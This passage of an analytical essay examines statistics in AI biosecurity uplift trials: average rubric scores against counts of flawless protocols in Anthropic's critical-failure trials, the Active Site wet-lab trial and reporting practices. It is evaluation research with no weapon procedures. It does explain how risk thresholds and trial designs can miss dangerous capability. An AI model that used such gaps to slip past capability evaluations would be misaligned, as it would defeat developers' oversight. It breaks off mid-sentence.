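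Specialists could therefore be much more likely to succeed than generalists with similar scores. But there are far more PhD microbiologists than leading specialists in any one disease, and the expected number of successes depends on the size of the group as well as each person's chance. If a model raised the chance of success by 5 percentage points for each of 100 specialists, it would add five expected successes, while an increase of only 0.1 points for each of 10,000 generalists would add ten. A trial with a few teams per group would almost certainly detect neither increase.

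## Average scores on plans that contain fatal errors

People who favor averages and people who favor counts also disagree about whether points earned on one part of a rubric can make up for points lost on another. A total score treats them as if they can. On a 96-point rubric, a protocol that earns 85 points but contains a fatal error scores higher than one that earns 65 and has no fatal error, even though only the second could succeed.

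Researchers who study exams call such a rule compensatory, because strength in one part compensates for weakness in another. A conjunctive rule requires every essential part to be good enough. Driving tests are partly conjunctive, since an examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, however well the candidate parks. A plan whose steps must all work follows a conjunctive rule, whatever method graders use to score it. Averaging scores across a trial arm also adds compensation between people, because one participant's excellent protocol offsets another's hopeless one.

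Answers can also lose points for fairly harmless reasons. On one of Anthropic's automated virology tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 of the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers, which often skipped small sub-steps that the rubric rewards, rather than to a real loss of ability. A competent reader may be able to fill in a missing sub-step, but leaving it out can lose as many points as an error that nobody would notice until the work failed.

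Defenders of the average can argue that higher-scoring plans tend to contain fewer fatal errors. If so, the average score is a good proxy for the number of fatal errors, even though it doesn't measure them directly.

### Eighteen ways to fail

In a trial described in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task, and recorded both average scores and critical failures. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which included 18 checks, often called gates, for critical failures. This trial is separate from the 2025 one on acquisition plans.

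| Model | Average score | Ratio to control | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The three models rank in the same order by average score and by fatal errors, which is consistent with the case for using averages. Part of the improvement may come from extra time, since participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic allowed for this by comparing each group with its own control arm.

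Anthropic had registered two signals of concern in advance: an average score more than twice the control arm's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The group using Opus 4.5 very nearly met the score condition. The control arm must have averaged about 0.34, so doubling it required 0.678, one percentage point more than the Opus 4.5 group achieved. But that group still averaged almost six critical failures per protocol, each of which would probably have made the protocol fail.

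Anthropic ran the trial again for Claude Mythos Preview, this time with biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence. Each participant had 16 working hours over three days, instead of the four days in the Opus 4.5 trial. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic describes a 96-point rubric and says that each of the 18 failures would guarantee that the procedure fails. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, with additional tools.

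| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is slightly lower than the 5.8 Anthropic reported in November. The new trial's control arm had six people with only the internet, and the earlier trial's had 11 people. Anthropic gives the control results and the average scores only in a chart. An unofficial summary of the system card, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6 critical failures for an internet-only control but doesn't specify which trial's. Its figures are approximate, since it also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6. Another unofficial set of notes, *Section 2*, gives average scores from 0.27 for the control to 0.68 for the model working alone. The 0.27 is probably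 from the new control arm, because the earlier one averaged about 0.34.

If 0.68 is the highest average in the chart, people with Mythos Preview scored at most about one percentage point higher than people with Opus 4.5, yet they made 1.3 fewer critical failures. So the average score may have stopped reflecting the number of fatal errors as those errors became rarer. This evidence is weak because it combines two trials run under different conditions and relies on a second-hand reading of a chart.

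The best protocols are more informative about success than either average. The average number of critical failures was about a third lower with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but the best protocol written with each model had two such failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two of the protocols had at least four critical failures.

### From an average number of errors to a chance of none

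Averaging the number of critical failures gives a drop from nine to seven the same weight as a drop from two to zero, even though only the drop to zero produces a protocol that might work.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Write *m* for the average number of critical failures. Assume that all 18 gates are equally hard, that everyone is equally likely to fail them, and that failing one gate says nothing about the others. Each gate then fails with probability *m*/18, and the chance of a flawless protocol, meaning one with no critical failures, is

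(1 − *m*/18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Source of the figure | Chance that a protocol is flawless | Chance of at least one flawless protocol among 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | People with Opus 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 5.6 | People with Opus 4.5 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 4.5 | Anthropic's signal of concern, November 2025 | 0.56% | 7% |
| 4.3 | People with Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 8% |
| 4.0 | Mythos Preview alone | 1.1% | 12% |
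| 1.8 | Anthropic's benchmark, April 2026 | 15% | 86% |

Going from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview removed 2.3 failures from the average protocol and added about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a flawless one. Removing another 2.5 failures, which would bring the average to 1.8, would add 14 percentage points. The two steps would look similar to a developer tracking only the average, but the second would raise the chance of a flawless protocol about twenty times as much. Most protocols would still fail at that point, and the average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of them to be flawless.

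The table also shows that Anthropic tightened its cut-off from fewer than 4.5 failures in November 2025 to fewer than 1.8 by April. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met the November condition, which Anthropic had said would be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". Anthropic had warned in November that its conditions were very conservative and might change, and it explains the April benchmark by noting that the task concerns a known, published protocol. Its description of the new trial doesn't mention the earlier cut-off.

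The model gives some support for the change, because 4.5 failures imply only about one flawless protocol in 180, while at 1.8 the chance is 27 times as high. But the trial's purpose had also changed. In November it tested for a capability threshold concerning state weapons programmes, and in April Anthropic listed it under known weapons, where the capability threshold is lower. The benchmark became harder to reach even though the capability threshold was now lower. Outsiders could have trusted the change more easily if Anthropic had reported the result against both cut-offs.

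Anthropic stresses that a large gap remains between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, even for experts. On the other hand, someone doing the work might notice an error and correct it. If people caught half of their critical errors in time, the average number remaining would fall from 4.3 to 2.15, and the model's chance of a protocol with no remaining critical errors would rise from 0.7% to 10%. The trial graded protocols as written, so it provides no evidence about how many errors people would catch.

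### When errors come together

Errors in a real protocol are not independent, because a single misunderstanding can cause several critical failures. Mythos Preview seems prone to this. Graders in another of Anthropic's trials saw it elaborate on users' unworkable ideas without questioning them. Suppose the 18 gates came in nine independent pairs, and both gates in a pair always failed together. The average would still be 4.3 critical failures, but the chance of a flawless protocol would be 8.6%, twelve times as high as if all 18 gates were independent.

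Differences between people have a similar effect. Suppose two of the 12 participants were skilled enough to average two failures, and the other ten averaged about 4.8. The overall average would again be 4.3, but the chance of a flawless protocol, averaged over the 12 people, would be 2.3%. Both kinds of correlation raise this chance by concentrating the failures in protocols that would have failed anyway, which leaves more protocols with none.

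Unequal gates instead lower the chance of a flawless protocol. Suppose 90% of people fail each of four gates and only 5% fail each of the other 14. The average is still 4.3 errors, but the chance of a flawless protocol is about one in 20,000. A model might improve the average by removing most of the easy errors without helping with the four gates that matter most.

The published results are weak evidence for both patterns. If everyone using Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to fail each gate, a group of ten would have produced a protocol with two or fewer failures only about one time in six, which suggests that some people were much better than others. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had between three and five failures each. Five independent runs would be that similar only about 8% of the time, so the model may have failed some of the same gates every time.

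The danger of repeated runs depends partly on whether a model's failures are independent. Mythos Preview working alone did at least as well as the median person using it, and a model can easily write a hundred protocols. If each had an independent 1.1% chance of being flawless, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one was, though the user would still have to recognise it. But if the model keeps failing the same gates, writing more protocols hardly helps.

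Without assumptions of this kind, we can infer very little about success from an average. An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 is compatible with any chance of a flawless protocol from zero to 76%. The upper figure is absurd, since it would require 24% of participants to fail every gate and everyone else to fail none. But the average would also have been about 4.3 if three of the 12 people with Mythos Preview had written flawless protocols and the other nine had made five or six critical failures each. A quarter of the participants would then have crossed the threshold without any warning from Anthropic's benchmark.

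Anthropic reported that nobody produced a flawless protocol. But zero successes out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, so 12 attempts are too few to tell whether the independent model's 0.7% is roughly right or far too low. If 0.7% is right, a trial would need about 400 people to have a 95% chance of producing at least one flawless protocol.

### A benchmark that one plan can meet

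For another trial in the same system card, Anthropic set a benchmark that a single participant could meet. Ten biologists with PhDs, again without a background in weapons or biodefence, had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. All of them used Mythos Preview, and several outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic would have considered the outcome notable if the graders had judged one plan both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, and if the results had also stood out from those with earlier models.

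No plan met this benchmark. Experts found technical gaps even in the highest-rated ones, and the graders thought the overall results were similar to those with earlier models.

Neither of the two main conditions is a good test on its own. In separate red-teaming exercises, experts consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic interprets those exercises on the assumption that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe. A workable plan from an expert therefore doesn't show that the model made the difference. A plan can also be useless even when a model contributed a great deal to it.

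It is very hard to judge whether a model made the difference to a particular plan. This trial had no arm without AI, so the graders had to estimate the uplift by reading the plans. The comparison with earlier models helps, but it can't show whether an unusually talented participant would have succeeded without AI.

For Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic replaced the ten individuals with five teams of three, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operational expert and someone experienced with language models. Every plan had critical gaps. The five plans may provide less evidence than five independent attempts would, because every team made the same central choice. Anthropic doesn't say what result would have counted as notable in this version.

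The June system card doesn't list the protocol trial among its evaluations, and Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 lists neither trial. The published figures on critical failures therefore stop at Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether later models have come closer to 1.8. Anthropic did state what would have been notable in the two April trials, but that wouldn't have answered Mowshowitz's complaint about the missing cut-off for Mythos 5.2, because neither benchmark defined a capability threshold.

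### One success or a better average

A rule that a single success can trigger fits the argument from harm well, because a workable plan is just as dangerous if eleven other people fail. In the hypothetical case of three flawless protocols out of 12, the first would trigger the rule, while the average would stay far above the benchmark.

Its main weakness is that the result depends on how many people take part. If each participant has a 5% chance of writing a qualifying plan, a trial with ten people will find at least one 40% of the time. The chance is 92% with 50 people and 23% with five teams. Teams of three may be more likely to succeed than individuals, which would make up for some of the difference. But a developer that wanted to avoid triggering the rule could run a smaller trial.

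Grading more bad plans also makes a false alarm more likely. If graders wrongly approved 2% of bad plans, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18% with ten bad plans and 64% with 50. Requiring several graders to agree reduces that chance, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. Anthropic may not have enough experts for this. Fewer than ten may have taken part in some of the human evaluations for Mythos 5.1, according to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which recommends recruiting more. Having enough experts matters even more for a rule that depends on a verdict about a single plan than for one based on an average.

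The average is steadier, and one badly graded protocol would hardly have changed it. If the spread of failures was roughly what the independent model predicts, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's average runs from about 3 to 5.5, which is enough to conclude that the true average was above 1.8, even with 12 people.

How early an average gives warning depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Under the independent model, a 12-person trial has a 50% chance of producing at least one flawless protocol when the average falls to about 2.7, and an 86% chance when it falls to 1.8. Anthropic's April benchmark of 1.8 would therefore usually be reached after the first flawless protocol had appeared. The November cut-off of 4.5 would usually be reached much earlier, when success was still very unlikely. Correlated errors would make flawless protocols appear even sooner, which is another reason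 not to wait for 1.8.

The two rules suit different decisions. An average that crosses a generous cut-off, such as 4.5, is a good reason to prepare safeguards and run a larger trial. A single plan that appears workable is a reason to act at once, starting by having new experts grade it without knowing the first graders' conclusions. If the new experts also find it workable, a poor average among the other participants is no reason to dismiss it.

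Anthropic used an intermediate rule when red-teamers rated Mythos Preview on its 0-to-4 uplift scale. For known weapons, a median of 2 or more would count as a meaningful signal. For new kinds of weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4, meaning insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

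Requiring a third of the experts to agree makes false alarms much rarer. Suppose each of 15 experts had a 5% chance of giving an undeserved 4. At least one would do so 54% of the time, but five or more would do so less than once in 1,000 trials. The rule is reasonable for ratings because all the experts are judging the same model. It would be a bad rule for plans, which differ from one another. A model that enabled one biologist in ten to write a workable plan would be extremely dangerous, but a third of the plans would almost never be workable, so the rule would usually miss the danger.

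## Whether higher scores lead to finished laboratory work

Even a protocol with no critical failures has to be carried out in a laboratory. Treating a rise in scores as a rise in danger therefore assumes that people who do better on paper will also get further in the laboratory. Two trials published in February 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence on this. In one, novices with AI models were far more accurate on computer-based biology problems than those without. In the other, run by Active Site, about as many novices finished a sequence of laboratory tasks without the models as with them.

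### The Active Site trial

Active Site's 153 novices had eight weeks for five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and a measurement exercise. Staff gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to work out which protocol to follow and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI arm could use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety filters, and both arms first had a four-hour lesson in using such models.

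The primary endpoint in Hong and colleagues' trial was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.759).

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
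| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture (*p* = 0.059), where people with AI succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (*p* = 0.025).

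The AI arm led on two of the three core tasks but trailed overall because different people succeeded at different tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on virus production, so everyone who finished virus production needed only cloning to complete all three. In the control arm, five of the nine people who finished virus production had also finished cloning, compared with only four of the 14 in the AI arm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, warns that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more of those 14 people had finished cloning, the AI arm would have been ahead.

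Physical thresholds also involve judgement, and the AI arm's lead in virus production depends on which criterion is used. After the last session, but before anyone analyzing the data knew who had been in which arm, the researchers lowered the yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, to allow for the small amounts of material they had supplied. The AI arm led 14 to 9 by that standard, but the arms were tied at ten people each on the task's intermediate milestone, which measured something slightly different.

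### How much the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for far more successes. Their pilot simulations gave completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and superforecasters in a survey predicted 12% and 27%. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI arm finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 17% finishing. An 80% chance of detection would have required roughly 20% of the AI arm to finish, or about 15 people instead of four.

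The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the risk difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes a 10-point rise for these tasks and participants. Righetti's scenario for lone attackers uses a 10-point rise, but it concerns people with degrees, and most of the trial's participants were undergraduates.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model to get a more precise estimate, allowing for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, it estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model assumes that the tasks have something in common, which pulls the sparse core-sequence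 result towards the others. This assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

They also divided every task except pipetting into steps, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 16.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four. A separate analysis of how far each person got avoids this problem. In that analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

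Progress through the steps probably rose in this trial, but the number of people who finished them all did not. Progress behaves like an average score, so the trial shows how averages and counts can lead to different conclusions.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured what novices could finish in 156 hours with mid-2025 models. This supports the claim that those models did not greatly improve novices' chances. It does not support the title of the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of those chances.

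### Novices who beat experts on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to coding and design exercises that took up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI.

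The reported 4.16-fold gain is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Novices with AI outperformed those without it on seven of the eight sets, and beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts also took. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which favors the novices in this comparison.

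The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices evidently missed much of the information the models could have provided.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology design exercise, in which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. This exercise was probably the closest of the eight to Active Site's subject. Zhang and colleagues think the model didn't help because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence either way. But it does suggest that access to a model can make no difference when people already have a good source.

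### Why the two results are compatible

Active Site estimated a ratio of probabilities, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task, while Zhang estimated a ratio of odds, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. These intervals can't be compared directly, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that the results conflict.

A large proportional gain on written tests can shrink in the laboratory only if the model provides less of the information that people need there, or if the people it helps are mostly those with poor technique. Laboratory work also takes skill that information from AI does not supply, but this alone would not reduce the gain. Suppose success requires both correct information and good technique, and the two are independent. If a model triples the chance of having correct information, it also triples the chance of success, however rare good technique is.

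Over half of Active Site's control arm mastered cell culture with the internet and practice, so no model could have raised that rate by more than a factor of 1.8. Zhang's control arm started at about 5%, which left far more room for improvement. Laboratory work also provides its own feedback, since someone whose cells have died knows that something went wrong and can search for the cause, watch a video and try again. Participants in both of Active Site's arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

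Cloning and virus production left plenty of room for improvement, but Hong and colleagues noticed that, at least in cloning, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the control arm, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

Other differences also make the two trials hard to compare directly. Both used OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but only 11% of Zhang's participants used Opus 4, and Active Site added GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Active Site's models had no safety filters, but Zhang's sometimes refused, although 90% of participants using them gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Half of Active Site's participants were studying biological subjects. Zhang's accuracy is an average over many separate problems, whereas Active Site's primary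 endpoint required the same person to succeed at three long tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the laboratory an urgent open question.

The best way to find out whether higher scores lead to finished laboratory work would be to grade people's written plans and then watch the same people carry them out. Neither trial did this. The nearest evidence comes from a reasoning test that most of Active Site's participants took at the end of the study. Each additional standard deviation on the test was associated with nearly double the odds of success in cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.91), slightly more than the 1.79 for having AI. Within this group of novices, neither prior biology experience nor heavier use of the models made a clear difference. So a paper test can predict success in the laboratory, but this one measured people's ability rather than the quality of their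 plans.

### A laboratory failure that began on paper

The usual explanation for the low completion rate is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, offered a different explanation for part of the low rate in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what had gone wrong in cloning.

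Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. They could make both choices at a desk. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the hands-on part. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

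On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, so more than half of these attempts were bound to fail before the hands-on work began. Of the remaining 29 people, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% instead of 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Models from 2026 recommended the right pieces and method, no longer made several of the other consequential mistakes, and were much less affected by poorly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

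The 41% is a best case, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at lab work, and those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. The notebook count covers only the AI arm, and people with only the internet may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often. If so, the models made no difference to that choice.

Better advice could still have changed the main result. Staff supplied ready-made materials for virus production, so participants could finish that task without finishing cloning. Fourteen people in the AI arm finished virus production. If all 14 had also finished cloning, 18% of the AI arm would have completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control arm, and the same statistical test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.03. If only 41% of them had finished cloning, about six people would have completed the core tasks, one more than in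 the control arm. Because the null result depends so much on one correctable error, it is weak evidence about the next generation of models.

It also makes the contrast between written tests and laboratory work less sharp. Part of the laboratory failure was of a kind that a written test can measure, and a test that asked this exact question in a novice's words might have predicted it. The existing tests didn't, although Active Site had chosen its models partly for their performance on benchmarks that included cloning problems. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

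Cloning also remains hard with newer models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan whole cloning experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a 27% pass rate on the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 48, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. Many of the failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would catch in a routine check. An expert with such a model may therefore be close to a working protocol, while a novice, who doesn't know the routine checks, may not be. Active Site's task was simplified, so success there is compatible with failure on this harder test.

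Most of the people who chose correctly still failed, so the reanalysis doesn't show that practical skill is unimportant. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. Active Site's cell culture result fits this well. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the control arm managed it alone. But much of Jia and colleagues' evidence concerns students, who have teachers, and only five of the 76 people in that control arm finished the whole sequence.

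### Two smaller tests at the bench

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a more favorable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favor about one time in four.

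A second attempt raised the AI arm's total to four successes. For the control arm, the paper gives a total of three but describes only two successes, one at each attempt. The trial is so small that the gap between the arms is 20 percentage points if three is correct and 40 if two is. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what novices can do by themselves.

Watching the participants work was more informative than counting how many succeeded. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A grader reading a written plan would be unlikely to find an error like that.

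The paper recommends choosing tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because otherwise a trial can't show much uplift. Active Site's core sequence met this condition, but too few people finished it to compare the groups. The advice is right if the model has a large effect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 12% takes about a quarter as many people as detecting one from 45% to 55%. But if the model multiplies the success rate by only about 1.4, a trial needs far more people when the control rate is 5% than when it is 50%.

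Results at the bench can also be better than results on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026), one of the task sets in Zhang's trial, includes writing a program for a laboratory robot. When researchers ran a model's programs on a real robot, all three experiments succeeded, a higher rate than in simulation. This is probably because the researchers showed the model each software error until none remained, whereas in simulation the model didn't always check its own work. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and a robot does some of the handwork that novices find difficult.

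### Righetti's lessons from running the trial

Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that such trials are too slow for commercial releases. Developers typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to a planned launch. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and Active Site published its results six months after the last session.

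Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster benchmark tests still predict what people can do. In the meantime, developers would release models based on benchmark results and tighten safeguards if a later trial had worrying results. Righetti acknowledges that this works only for releases a developer can reverse, which rules out models whose weights are public.

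Staffing a trial like this is harder than funding it. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti notes that giving existing participants another model to use is straightforward. Measuring that model's effect separately would cost more because it would need its own arm.

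The trial also covered only one kind of threat, a novice doing established laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps expert teams design something new will be much harder, because the experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed definition of success. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting these studies now.

Righetti warns against treating any trial as conclusive, because nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Trials may underestimate them because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well (40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image) and because other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. But Active Site's participants had a free, fully stocked laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so their completion rates probably overstate what a novice could do alone.

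Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop and test. That requires deciding in advance which result would trigger their use. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points in completion as an example of a worrying result. Such a rise is easier to interpret now that the trial has established how few novices finish without AI.

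In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved noticeably closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's answers.

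## How to report a trial so that both quantities can be read

Readers can't work out how many people reached the threshold from average scores alone, or how close everyone else came from the number of successes alone. Reporting both numbers fixes most of this and takes one extra line. Other summaries fill particular gaps, and the ten-person example is a good test of them because Model X raised nearly everyone's score, while Model Y took two people past 80.

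### The same scores in different summaries

| Summary | Internet only | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (gain) | 38.9 | 59.8 (+20.9) | 40.8 (+1.9) |
| Median score (gain) | 32 | 58.5 (+26.5) | 32 (0) |
| Share reaching 80 (exact 95% interval) | 0% (0 to 31%) | 0% (0 to 31%) | 20% (3 to 56%) |
| Two highest scores | 74, 78 | 75, 79 | 83, 86 |
| Share scoring below 40 / 60 / 80 | 60 / 80 / 100% | 0 / 50 / 100% | 60 / 80 / 80% |
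| Third-lowest score (gain) | 22 | 50 (+28) | 22 (0) |
| Second-highest score (gain) | 74 | 75 (+1) | 83 (+9) |
| Number reaching 70 / 75 / 80 / 85 | 2 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Average distance to 80 among those who fell short | 41.1 | 20.2 | 50.1 |
| Mean gain of the eight weakest / two strongest people | – | 25.9 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 8.5 |
| Average critical failures per plan | 6.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
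| Plans with no critical failure | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| People who got through at least three of five stages | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The figures in the last three rows can't be calculated from the scores alone, so they are invented separately. They are based on the assumptions that the plan has five stages, that graders also looked for critical failures, and that only the two plans scoring above 80 had none.

The median protects well against a single odd score, like the 56 in Reflection's trial of Beam. But it depends only on the middle of the group, so Model Y could have raised four of the ten people's scores to 100 without changing it.

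The share who reach 80 is the only row that gives the threshold-crossing probability directly. Its exact interval comes from the binomial distribution and is very wide with ten people. The 26% limit given earlier for zero successes out of ten is lower than 31% because it was one-sided. Model X's 79 and 42 also count as the same result in this row.

The highest scores are easy to report and immediately show what Model Y did, but they are only comparable between arms of equal size. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten people will on average be 1.5 SDs above the mean and the best of 50 will be 2.2 SDs above it, so a larger arm looks more dangerous just because it has more people.

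The most informative option is to list or plot every score. A cumulative plot has one line per arm, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of people at or below that score on the vertical axis. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, point out that such a plot shows both quantities. The horizontal gap between two lines is the gain in score, and the vertical gap at the threshold is the difference in success rates. Model X's line would lie far to the right of the internet-only line at the bottom and almost touch it at the top. Model Y's line would follow the internet-only line up to a score of 41 and then move away from it.

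Gains at chosen percentiles are the horizontal gaps written as numbers. If a report has no room for a plot, they are probably the best short description of how the two models differ. Model X's gains are +28 near the bottom and +1 near the top, while Model Y's are 0 and +9. These gains compare positions in the ranking, so they don't show how much any one person improved. In a trial with separate arms, a person who scores 86 with Model Y might have scored 78 or 12 without it. Results by starting level help distinguish these cases, as long as the researchers measure skill beforehand with a separate test.

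Counting crossings at several thresholds shows how much the comparison depends on the threshold. Model X leads at 70, the models tie at 75 with two crossings each, and only Model Y has any at 80.

The average distance still to go can mislead if it includes only people who fell short. That average is 50.1 points with Model Y and 41.1 with only the internet, but Model Y's is higher because the two people nearest the threshold crossed it and so dropped out of the average. Counting them as zero and averaging over all ten people gives 40.1 for Model Y, 41.1 for the internet and 20.2 for Model X. Economists calculate the poverty gap the same way, counting people above the poverty line as having no shortfall.

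An average number of critical failures has the same weakness as an average score, and here it makes Model X look much more dangerous than Model Y. The number of flawless plans correctly ranks Model Y as more dangerous. The number of people who reach a middle stage also makes Model X look more dangerous, so a report that uses stages should give the count at every stage, including the last. In Active Site's trial, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but no more people finished the whole sequence in that arm than in the other.

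### Two successes against none

Suppose the results for Model Y and for the internet had come from a trial with ten different people in each arm. If the same two people would have succeeded in either arm, the chance that random assignment put both of them in the Model Y arm is

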